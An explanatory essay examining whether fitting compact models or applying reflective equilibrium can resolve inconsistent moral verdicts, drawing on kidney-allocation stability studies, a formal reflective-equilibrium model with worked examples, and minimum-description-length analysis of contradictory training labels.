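# Can pressure towards coherence correct inconsistent moral judgments in a learned model?

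## When do two moral judgments contradict each other?

People's moral judgments are not always consistent. Someone may hold that lying is always wrong and still approve of a particular lie, and two people who know all the same facts about a case often disagree about what ought to happen in it. One principle of the psychological theory in *Psychology of moral reasoning* is that human beliefs about what is moral are neither complete nor consistent. Philosophers have a standard remedy, reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises judgments about cases and general principles in light of each other until they agree.

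Another remedy, from machine learning, is to fit one compact model to thousands of human verdicts, even though some of them clash. A verdict is a moral judgment about one particular case, such as "pushing him is wrong", and a compact model reproduces many verdicts from few principles or parameters. Because the model has no room to store every verdict separately, it will fail to reproduce some of them. The hope is that these are the verdicts people ought to give up.

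Here, a label is a verdict recorded as the target output for one training example. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Generalisation is what the model does with cases outside its training examples. For example, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, based on four features: the decades of life each patient would gain, their number of children, their past drinking and their past serious crimes. The researchers trained a separate model on the 60 or so choices from each session, using each choice as a label. They then computed the model's output for all 6,561 possible pairs of patients, nearly all of which the participant had never judged.

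### Six kinds of inconsistency

The word "inconsistent" covers several different situations, and a learner that removes inconsistency does something different in each.

1. One person judges the same case differently on two days. On Monday she says that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, and a week later she says that he may.
2. One person judges the same case differently under two descriptions. He approves of a policy that will save 200 of 600 people and condemns it on hearing that 400 of the 600 will die.
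3. One person judges two cases differently although they differ only in something she calls irrelevant. She condemns a bribe taken by a politician of the other party, excuses the same bribe in her own, and insists that party makes no difference.
4. A verdict clashes with a principle the judge holds. He believes that lying is always wrong and says that a neighbour did right to lie about the refugees in her cellar.
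5. Three comparisons form a cycle. She thinks it better to treat Ana than Ben, better to treat Ben than Carl, and better to treat Carl than Ana.
6. Two people disagree. One would give the kidney to the older patient with three children, the other to the younger patient with none.

Strictly speaking, two judgments contradict each other when they cannot both be correct. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances meet this test by definition. (They assume that moral judgments can be correct, in a sense loose enough for most theories of what moral language means.) So the changed mind, the redescribed case and the disagreement between two people all involve contradictory judgments, as long as the two descriptions in the second situation refer to the same case. But none of these situations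 requires anyone to believe a contradiction. The woman who changed her mind about the surgeon no longer holds her first view, and two people who disagree may each be consistent. These distinctions are lost in a training set, which contains one input with two opposite labels, regardless of who supplied them or when.

A verdict that clashes with a principle contradicts it if the principle has no exceptions. "Lying is always wrong" rules out even one permissible lie, but "lying is wrong unless something more important is at stake" does not, and people rarely say which they mean. Judging that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A is a contradiction only if we also assume that "better than" is transitive, which some philosophers dispute.

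Redescription is hard to get rid of, though it may look like the easiest of the six to dismiss as carelessness. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 people and found that the way a researcher asks the question can reverse which of two acts people judge more moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that the order of the cases also affects judgments, even those of professional philosophers.

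### Like cases

Applying the rule "treat like cases alike" takes more than logic, because it requires a judgment about whether the cases differ in a morally relevant way. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) illustrates this with a story taken from the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapses at a family's door. The mother concludes that they must surrender him, since the Nazis will murder them all if they find him there. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive instead of Jan. She finds the thought of giving up Marius repugnant, can see no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and changes her mind about Jan.

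Written out, her beliefs before the change are these:

1. This family ought to surrender Jan.
2. The Oslo family ought not to surrender Marius.
3. No morally relevant difference separates the two cases.
4. Cases with no morally relevant difference between them deserve the same verdict.

The first two claims concern different people in different towns and are logically compatible. A contradiction arises only when the third and fourth are added. Hardly anyone rejects the fourth, so whether there is a contradiction depends on the third, which already takes a moral position. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that calling a factor morally irrelevant is part of a moral theory, although some factors are irrelevant on nearly every theory. Paulo himself thinks the mother's trouble is more naturally understood as a practical inconsistency,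 because her two responses would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of choices about which patient should receive a kidney, cites earlier findings that the general public counts a patient's dependents and criminal record as morally relevant. Suppose that two patients differ only in that one has a conviction, and a judge prefers the other. She contradicts herself if she thinks doctors should ignore crime, but not if she thinks it matters. The label is the same either way, so nobody can detect this sort of inconsistency from the labels alone. Someone first has to decide which features are relevant, and in practice the designer of a model does part of this by choosing its inputs. A model with four inputs treats any two patients who match on all four as the same patient, while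 for a model that takes in a full written description, almost no two cases are exactly alike.

### Obligations that collide

Some moral judgments that seem to contradict each other may not. Bernard Williams makes the classic argument for this in "Ethical Consistency" (1965), which also appears in his *Problems of the Self*. He grants that people can hold beliefs that contradict each other outright, but he focuses on a person who ought to do each of two things and cannot do both. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) gives the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same time. Both obligations are real, and they conflict because she cannot be in both places at seven, not because they are logically inconsistent.

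Williams extends this to cases that look more like contradictions. Agamemnon, in the Greek story, must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. It seems that he both ought to kill her and ought not to. Williams redescribes this as two duties, to further the expedition and to refrain from the killing, and a goddess has made it impossible to fulfil both. Even without this redescription, the two judgments do not by themselves contradict each other, because the contradictory of "he ought to do it" is "it is not the case that he ought to do it", which is different from "he ought not to do it".

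Deriving a contradiction from Mary's evening requires two more principles. The first, agglomeration, holds that if she ought to do A and ought to do B, then she ought to do both A and B. The second holds that "ought" implies "can". By agglomeration, Mary ought to be at both the airport and the gym at seven. But she cannot be at both, so by the second principle it is not the case that she ought to be. Williams keeps the second principle and rejects agglomeration. He argues that a person in Mary's position thinks she ought to do each thing but never thinks she ought to do both.

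Beirlaen agrees that agglomeration, the inference from two separate obligations to an obligation to fulfil both, causes problems when obligations conflict, but thinks that rejecting it entirely goes too far. Suppose the law requires Smith either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. Intuitively, he ought to perform the alternative service, but standard systems need agglomeration to derive this. Beirlaen therefore proposes to allow agglomeration only when the agent can fulfil both obligations.

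The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus made a parallel argument about rules in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, she counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. For example, a defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and be candid with the court. These duties conflict whenever a client commits perjury, but they would never conflict in a world where clients always told the truth, so the rules are consistent by Marcus's test. She adds that guilt is still appropriate in such dilemmas, according to the abstract on PhilArchive.

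McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) argues that an adequate moral theory must rule out dilemmas of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a second way to derive a contradiction from them, which doesn't use agglomeration. Suppose Mary ought to be at the airport and also ought to be at the gym. Being at the gym means not being at the airport, so she ought not to be at the airport, and her going there is both obligatory and forbidden. The premises of this version are harder to give up. Opponents of dilemmas also argue that a mother who can save only one of her two children has a single obligation, to save one or the other. Fives (2024) objects to the weight that Williams places on regret, because a further argument is needed to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

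Whether a learner's labels contradict each other depends largely on the question they answer. If they record separate obligations ("she ought to keep this promise"), Mary's two labels can both be right, and a model that drops one to become consistent loses a true judgment. If they record a final choice, as the kidney labels do, different answers exclude each other, but the label leaves out the losing patient's claim entirely.

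### How steady one person's verdicts are

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how often people contradict themselves over a week. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which causing one death would save five people, and gave them the same dilemmas six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Of all the ratings, 49% changed, by nearly two points on average. Much of this was a change of emphasis, but 14% of all ratings changed more seriously, crossing the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The rate ranged from 8% for a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for his organs to 20% for a switch that diverts poisonous gas. Among the participants, 46% never crossed the midpoint on any of the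 six dilemmas.

People might have changed their minds for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by bringing 241 of the participants back for a third round, since a reasoned change should mostly last. But a person who had crossed the midpoint once had nearly five times the odds of crossing it again, back to the side where they had started. Participants who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the crossings. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because people often misreport their reasons, and some of the movement may be measurement error from an online survey that participants took less seriously than they would a real emergency. The artificiality of the dilemmas probably doesn't fully explain the instability. Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that answers to two general moral questionnaires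 were about as stable as verdicts on dilemmas.

The kidney experiments had fewer people and many more repetitions. Boerstler and colleagues asked for 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They included the same six pairs of patients in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which used five features and showed each repeated pair twice per session. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice, so it could not fall below 50%. Stability was about 99% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. It was between 86% and 90% on the four pairs that divided the participants, which means people departed from their usual choice 10 to 14% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 10 to 18%). Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly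 stable.

This 14% measures something different from the 14% from the dilemmas. Someone who departs from her usual choice in 14% of her answers will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), so such a person is less consistent on divisive pairs than the matching figures suggest.

Haste does not seem to be the cause. On the divisive pairs in the second study, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one instance. A better predictor was how close the call was. To measure closeness, Boerstler and colleagues fitted each person's choices with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard model for paired comparisons:

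log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses patient A, a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and β₁ is the weight this person gives to that feature. Each patient in effect receives a single score, and the wider the gap between the scores, the more likely the person is to choose the patient with the higher one. On the divisive pairs, people with a wider gap made more stable choices (correlation 0.43).

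So which way a person answers on a given day may be noise, meaning variation that no feature of the case predicts, even though the amount of noise is partly predictable. Changing an answer also may not be a mistake, because someone who is indifferent between two patients can pick one today and the other tomorrow under a stable policy, though, as the authors observe, the choice still matters to the patients.

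The researchers also compared whole models. Two models trained on different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73 to 75% for models of different people. The small gap is partly an artefact. When the researchers replaced each participant with a fixed rule, applied without exception, the session models still agreed only 88% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to determine a rule. The models of different people were also trained on every session, which should make them less erratic. The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake.

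### A mistake or a missing feature

In the retests, the researchers kept the case the same. Outside the laboratory, conflicting verdicts are usually about cases that differ in some way. One of the verdicts may then be mistaken, or both may be right because the cases differ in a morally relevant feature that nobody has described.

Paulo illustrates two ways to respond to such a conflict with an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people think it is wrong to let a child drown in a nearby pond to save a new suit, but acceptable to buy luxuries with money that could feed a starving child abroad. A reader who sees a conflict here can revise whichever judgment seems less tenable, or she can propose a difference between the cases, for instance that only she can reach the drowning child while many people could help the starving one. She then needs to test that proposal, which Singer does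 by imagining other people around the pond who do nothing. If she still thinks she must wade in, the presence of others doesn't justify judging the cases differently, and she has to find another difference or revise one of her judgments.

A model that receives only labels and a fixed list of inputs has no such test. For example, if the labels come from a hospital's past decisions, they might favour the younger patient in 990 cases and the older one in ten cases that look the same. Those ten may be mistakes, or they may be the only cases in which the older patient had waited years longer, if the hospital never recorded waiting times. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so a compact model that overrules the ten decisions could be either correcting errors or introducing them.

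Even when the cases really are alike, their likeness does not determine which of the two clashing verdicts to give up. Singer hoped his readers would keep their verdict about the pond and change the one about famine. A reader who instead decided she may walk past the pond would be just as consistent. Marius's mother would also have been consistent if she had answered that the family in Oslo should hand over her son.

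## How does reflective equilibrium settle contradictions, and can it be computed?

Reflective equilibrium has no fixed rule for which of two conflicting judgments to give up. The choice depends on how well each fits with the person's other beliefs.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955, when writing about logic. He argued that the rules of deduction are justified if they agree with the inferences people actually accept, and that those inferences are justified if they follow the rules. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023) quotes the passage in which Goodman admits that this looks circular but calls the circle virtuous. People change a rule when they cannot accept what follows from it, and they give up an inference when it breaks a rule they want to keep.

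John Rawls brought the approach to ethics. In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), he proposed testing moral principles against the considered judgments of competent people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he named the method and stressed that the judgments may change as well as the principles. A considered judgment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, is one a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is neither scared nor upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls would also discard hesitant judgments.

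A person reaches a narrow equilibrium by matching principles to their initial judgments, with only minor corrections. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, as did Norman Daniels, who developed the distinction in 1979. To reach it, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as those about human psychology or what a person is.

### One clash, step by step

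The man in the earlier example believes that lying is always wrong, but he also thinks his neighbour was right to lie about the refugees in her cellar. He first checks whether both are considered judgments. If he approves of the lie only because the neighbour is a friend, he sets that judgment aside, which removes the contradiction.

If his verdict about the neighbour survives, he then collects his other verdicts about lying and looks for principles that fit them. Two candidates are "lying is always wrong" and "lies that cheat someone are wrong". The second is consistent with his verdict about the neighbour, so if he stopped at a narrow equilibrium, he would probably adopt it and drop the old rule.

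To reach a wide equilibrium, he also asks why lying is wrong at all. He may hold a theory that people can cooperate only if they can always rely on each other's word. That theory favours the strict rule, so he might conclude that the neighbour did wrong after all. Daniels adds an independence constraint, which requires the background theory to have some support other than the judgments it is meant to back up. If the man believes the theory about cooperation only because he thinks all lying is wrong, the theory gives him no new reason to think so. He keeps adjusting his principles, verdicts and background theories until they agree.

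### A formal model

This description leaves open how many verdicts a person should give up for a simpler principle. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answer this question with a model that a computer can run.

A topic in the model is a list of n sentences and their negations, and a fixed set of deductive arguments that connect them. The person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts, including both general beliefs and verdicts. They cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they can contradict each other in ways that only an argument reveals. Her theory, T, is a set of sentences from the same list that serve as principles, and it must be fully consistent. The content of T is everything that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

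Three measures, each between 0 and 1, rate the combination of commitments and theory.

- Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. It is A = 1 − (d/n)². To get d, add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies and on which the person has no view.
- Systematicity measures how much follows from how few principles. It is S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle scores 1.
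- Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives. It is F = 1 − (e/n)², where e is the number of initial commitments that the person has reversed or dropped. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The three weights are not negative and add up to 1.

The person starts with her initial commitments. She holds them fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z, then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats these two steps until she reaches a fixed point, where neither step changes anything. Faithfulness is always measured against her initial commitments, so she can't drift away from them unnoticed in small steps.

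In each step she either keeps what she has, because nothing scores higher, or moves to something with a strictly higher Z. She can therefore never return to a state she has left. Since a finite list of sentences allows only finitely many states, she must eventually stop.

A fixed point need not be the best available state, because she never changes her theory and commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues call the best available state a global optimum. They reserve the term "full RE state" (here, full equilibrium) for a global optimum whose commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

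In one of their examples, the person starts with four commitments. Three follow from a single principle, and the fourth contradicts one of those three. The model drops the fourth. A compact model would treat the ten unusual decisions in the hospital's records in roughly the same way, with the same risk of discarding a correct judgment.

### A numerical example

The arithmetic is easier in a variant that Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested alongside the original. It leaves out the squares, so that for example F = 1 − e/n. Let the man's topic consist of seven sentences:

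1. Lying is always wrong.
2. Lies that cheat someone are wrong.
3. Lies that cheat no one are permissible.
4. It is wrong to lie to a buyer about a car's brakes.
5. It is wrong to lie to a friend to get a loan.
6. The neighbour was wrong to lie about the refugees.
7. It is wrong to lie to keep a birthday party secret.

Sentence 1 implies 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Sentence 2 implies 4 and 5. Sentence 3 implies that 6 and 7 are false. The man starts out accepting 1, 4 and 5 and rejecting 6 and 7, and has no view on 2 and 3. His commitments are inconsistent because he accepts 1 but rejects 6 and 7, which it implies.

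He could make sentence 1 his whole theory and accept everything that follows from it. Account and systematicity are then both 1, but he has reversed two of his initial commitments, about the neighbour and the party, so faithfulness is 5/7. Alternatively, he could adopt sentences 2 and 3 together. Account is again 1, but systematicity falls to 6/7 because the theory has two principles and seven sentences of content. He has reversed only one initial commitment, the strict rule, so faithfulness is 6/7.

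| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Z if he keeps the strict rule | Z if he keeps the two exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.971 | 0.907 |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.914 | 0.929 |

The man ends up condemning the neighbour under the first set of weights, which Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples, and giving up the rule under the second. In both cases the better state in the table is the global optimum, and the alternating steps reach it. As long as account outweighs faithfulness, the optimum in this example depends only on whether systematicity outweighs faithfulness. His verdicts and arguments are the same in both cases, so only the weights determine which way he revises.

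In the variant of the model without squares, contradictions aren't repaired if faithfulness has more weight than account. Freivogel and Cacean prove this in an appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*. Reversing a commitment that the theory contradicts raises Z by αA/n through account and lowers it by at most αF/n through faithfulness. If αA is larger than αF, the reversal always raises Z overall, and every global optimum is a full equilibrium. If αF is larger, every global optimum contains all the initial commitments, including contradictory ones, so the man would go on believing both that lying is always wrong and that the neighbour did nothing wrong. In the original model, the squares make the change between these two cases gradual.

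The example is also sensitive to wording. If the list had an eighth sentence, "a lie is wrong if and only if it cheats someone", that single principle could replace sentences 2 and 3. It would score as high on systematicity as the strict rule and higher on faithfulness, so the version with exceptions would score higher overall whenever account outweighs faithfulness. The model counts principles but doesn't measure how complicated each one is. Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles off the list, but then whoever draws up the list decides part of the question in advance.

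### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran their model from 500 random starting points on one small set of arguments. Of these runs, 95% ended at a global optimum, and 75% of those were full equilibria. Freivogel and Cacean tested much more varied conditions (described in their report's *Introduction*). They combined 200 random sets of arguments, on six to nine sentences each, with 20 random sets of initial commitments and 36 sets of weights. They ran every combination in four versions of the model, which either kept or dropped the squares and either allowed a free choice at each step or changed only one sentence at a time, for a total of 576,000 set-ups.

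In the original version, 74% of global optima had consistent commitments, but about 55% of the starting points were already consistent. The chapter *Consistency* separates the two groups. For inconsistent starting points, only 50% of the global optima and 46% of the fixed points that the step-by-step process reached were consistent. For consistent starting points, only about 5% of the global optima were inconsistent. Full equilibria were rarer than in the first simulations. According to the chapter *Full RE States*, they made up 12% of global optima in the original version and 27% in the version without squares.

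These averages cover all 36 sets of weights, including many that favour faithfulness. In all four versions, consistency was highest when account had more weight than faithfulness. So the finding that half of the inconsistencies survive depends mostly on the mix of weights the researchers chose to test. They also don't regard a low share of full equilibria as a failure in itself, because a person may have good reason not to make all her beliefs fit one theory.

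Without faithfulness to the initial judgments, coherence barely narrows down what to believe. Freivogel and Cacean left out weights of zero because they "break" the model. In their example, faithfulness has a weight of zero, and every theory with a single principle becomes an optimum, as long as the person accepts whatever follows from it. The man could then adopt "lies that cheat no one are permissible" or its negation and do equally well.

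The opposite worry is that the method is too conservative and only tidies up a person's prejudices. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, compared the model with two deliberately unambitious procedures. One finds a minimal set of principles behind the initial commitments and accepts what follows from them. The other leaves consistent commitments alone and drops one at random if they are inconsistent. Across 11,250 set-ups, the model did better than these procedures when its weights strongly favoured account and systematicity, and worse or no better with a second set of weights. Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative, but the result supports only the weaker claim that some weights avoid the problem. He also measured success by how far the commitments moved, whether inconsistency remained and how simple the principles were, so a person could do well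 on all three by moving from one prejudice to a simpler one.

The model takes a lot of computation to run. Freivogel and Cacean mention in their *Summary* that a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each, so she has 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) combinations to consider whenever she revises her commitments. Changing one sentence at a time avoids this but can miss improvements that need two changes at once. All the published percentages come from topics with nine sentences or fewer, and the researchers decline to extrapolate from them.

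### Whether different people end in the same place

Two people who start from different judgments could both apply reflective equilibrium correctly and still disagree. Even one person can face a tie, as in one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, where the initial commitments fit two incompatible principles equally well. Both resulting states are global optima, and a random choice decides between them. In their model, every global optimum can be reached by starting from its own commitments.

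Freivogel found in "Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?" (2023) that the model does not produce unique results but does increase agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter are more pessimistic in "Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium" (2023). They built a different model, of a whole community in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. The two findings are compatible, since people can move closer together without agreeing completely.

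### Other ways to compute coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard treats coherence as a problem of satisfying constraints, most fully in *Coherence in Thought and Action* (2000). When two beliefs support each other, a person satisfies the constraint between them by accepting both or rejecting both. When two beliefs conflict, she satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division into accepted and rejected beliefs satisfies the greatest total weight. In the lying case, the strict rule and the verdict about the neighbour conflict, and whichever has the stronger connections to other accepted beliefs will tend to be accepted. Beisbart and colleagues object that this account describes only coherence, because it doesn't distinguish a person's commitments from the theory that systematises them.

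Another approach treats a person's judgments as degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. She is in equilibrium when she accepts exactly what follows from the comprehensive theory she considers most probable. This approach reflects the fact that people hold some judgments much more firmly than others, which the model with weights leaves out. If the man is 95% sure that the neighbour did nothing wrong, he can consistently be at most 5% sure that lying is always wrong, because the two cannot both be true. If he is 60% sure of the rule, he has to lower one figure or the other to reach equilibrium. This account describes only the end point, so it doesn't determine which.

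Gregor Betz, who co-wrote the 2021 model, and Kyle Richardson applied the idea to neural language models in 2022. They trained models on artificial texts by simulated authors, each of whom had consistent beliefs. The models came out inconsistent because they learned how often the authors asserted each sentence, and the majority views in a group can contradict each other even when no member's views do. Suppose one author believes that all lies are wrong and that a certain remark was a lie, so she condemns the remark. A second believes that all lies are wrong but that the remark wasn't a lie. A third believes that it was a lie but that some lies are fine. If the last two both excuse the remark, most of the authors believe that all lies are wrong, most believe that the remark was a lie, and most deny that it was wrong. Betz and Richardson then had the models train further on their own output,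 using a procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium, which reduced the inconsistency. The experiment shows that a neural network can revise its own beliefs towards coherence, although the artificial world it used was much simpler than ethics.

### How far training resembles reflective equilibrium

When researchers fit a compact model to labelled verdicts, they often minimise a sum of two terms:

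total cost = misfit to the labels + λ × complexity of the model

Fit to the labels resembles faithfulness, since both measure how many of the original judgments survive. The complexity term resembles systematicity, and the designer sets the balance between the two by choosing the constant λ. Account has no counterpart, because such a model's only commitments are its outputs, which follow from its parameters. The model is always like the man after he has accepted everything his theory implies. The constant λ largely determines the only thing left to settle, which is which labels to overrule for the sake of simplicity.

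The resemblance is weaker when it comes to reasons. The man could ask why the neighbour's lie seemed right to him and whether the same reason applied to the birthday party, but a label records only his verdict. The formal model of Beisbart and colleagues includes reasons only in the form of deductive arguments. A learner given only cases and labels is given no reasons, so it has to find any connection between two verdicts in the features of the cases.

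Reflective equilibrium also filters its starting judgments. Designers can partly imitate this by discarding labels that people gave in a hurry or reversed a week later, but it isn't obvious that they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes an objection to Rawls's rule against hesitant judgments. A person with far-right convictions may feel some weak sympathy for equality and liberty, and if he discards every judgment he is unsure of, he loses the ones that might have corrected the rest.

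Background theory makes the largest difference. A small network that predicts kidney allocations has no information about psychology or economics, whereas language models have at least been trained on a good deal of both. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that the way companies train language models already resembles the wide method. His main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles. The answers correspond to judgments and the list to moral principles. In his view, the main thing missing is a way for judgments to change the principles. The principles stay fixed during training, however badly they fit a firm judgment about a case, whereas reflective equilibrium might require changing them. A company can revise its list before it trains the next model, but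 people then make that revision.

Brophy makes a philosophical comparison but runs no experiment, and he concedes that language models may lack consciousness and genuine understanding. He answers the charge that the method organises prejudice with the usual reply that filtering and independent background theories can expose bad intuitions. This reply needs more support for a language model than he gives it. A model learns its background theories from the same human writing as its moral judgments, so it is unclear whether those theories could meet Daniels's independence constraint.

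Some philosophers would reject any attempt to compute an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kenneth Walden the view that reflective equilibrium is what remains once people accept that they cannot set criteria of success before considering the subject. On this view, they must decide along the way what counts as a justification, or even as consistency. But a program and a training run both need an achievement function before they start. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose them. If each person may choose, the man with the two weightings in the table could defend either conclusion about his neighbour.

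## What does a neural network do with contradictory labels?

What a network does with contradictory labels depends on whether they belong to the same input. If they do, the network has to give one output for all of them, and training pushes the probabilities in that output towards the frequency of each label. If the inputs differ, even slightly, the network can give each its own output, so it may memorise a label that doesn't fit the others as an exception or apply a general rule that contradicts it. Researchers have studied this mostly with images and arithmetic, where they know which labels are false.

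### One case, two labels

Suppose that 100 judges read the same description of a case, and 70 of them label it "wrong" and 30 "not wrong". The network outputs a probability q that the label is "wrong". Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that charges −log₂ q bits for each example labelled "wrong" and −log₂(1 − q) bits for each of the others. The average charge is

loss = −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

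The average loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.88 bits. A more confident output has a higher loss (1.10 bits at q = 0.9 and 2.00 bits at q = 0.99) because the loss on each of the 30 minority labels becomes very large. The best output therefore matches the frequency of the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that the expected loss is the entropy of the labels, which no model can reduce, plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies.

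At that point the network's output reflects how the judges are split, not which of them are right. Someone still has to turn 0.7 into a verdict, for example by drawing an answer at random with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Two answers drawn this way will differ about 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), roughly as often as two judges picked at random.

The other way is to always choose the most likely answer. The model then outputs "wrong" every time and never contradicts itself on this case, but it gives the same verdict whether the labels split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the labels vary. If a participant in the kidney study departed from her usual choice 14% of the time and those departures were noise, she would probably want the model to restore her usual choice. But if the 30 judges noticed something that the other 70 overlooked, choosing the most likely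 answer discards the better verdict.

This method also settles each case separately, so it does nothing to make verdicts on different cases consistent. The majority answers to several questions can still contradict each other, as with the three authors who disagreed about the lie.

### The price of an exception

When the inputs differ, the choice between storing and overruling a verdict is easier to analyse in terms of description length. If a sender has to transmit 1,000 verdicts to someone who already has the case descriptions, she can send a model, followed by a list of the cases it gets wrong. This is a two-part code, and its description length is the total number of bits in both parts. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that makes this total smallest.

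Suppose the verdicts come from a hospital that does record waiting times. The rule "favour the younger patient" takes 50 bits to state and agrees with 960 of the 1,000 decisions. Listing the 40 exceptions takes about n × H(e) bits, where n is the number of verdicts, e is the share of exceptions, and H is the binary entropy:

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

With e = 0.04 this comes to 242 bits, or about six per exception. The sender could shorten the list by adding a feature to the rule, such as "unless the older patient has waited much longer". We assume this lengthens the rule by 60 bits.

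| Model | Bits for the model | Exceptions left | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 50 | 40 | 242 | 292 |
| Rule and a feature that explains 30 exceptions | 110 | 10 | 81 | 191 |
| Rule and a feature that explains 5 exceptions | 110 | 35 | 219 | 329 |

The feature is worth adding if it explains 30 exceptions but not if it explains only five; the break-even point is 13. With only five, the shortest code leaves out waiting times and lists the five verdicts as errors, along with the other 35. The result would be the same even if those five were the most careful decisions in the hospital's records.

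The receiver can rebuild all 1,000 verdicts from the model and the list of exceptions. The listed verdicts are overruled only if someone discards the list and applies the model alone. A neural network has no separate list, but it can store exceptions in its parameters, and then it reproduces them.

A learner would be more likely to preserve the five verdicts in a larger dataset. Describing a model takes the same number of bits however many verdicts it covers, while the number of bits needed for the exceptions grows with the number of verdicts. At the same rates, the waiting-time feature saves about 0.023 bits per verdict, so including it shortens the total description from about 2,600 verdicts onwards. The number of bits a feature takes also depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a broad range of other data, reduces the number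 of bits needed for complex features. A language model that has already learned from many texts about transplant waiting lists might need far fewer than 60 bits for the waiting-time feature.

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch features at the same point as the shortest code. Their networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than five. Each image contained three clues: the shape of the digit, a colour that often went with the answer, and a small watermark from a bank of arbitrary patterns. To estimate how many bits it takes to describe a clue, the researchers added up the extra loss a network has on new examples while it is still learning to use the clue. By this measure, a clue is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

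In one set of experiments the networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In another they relied on shape first, then on the watermarks once they had enough data. The dataset sizes at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The theory's main idealisation is to treat the clues as cleanly separate, so it predicts sudden switches, whereas the networks switched gradually.

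The move to watermarks suggests a risk in using large datasets of moral verdicts. More data can help a network learn a rare but legitimate consideration it would otherwise miss, but it can also lead the network to learn the peculiarities of whoever supplied the labels, such as one consultant's habits.

### Networks have room for exceptions

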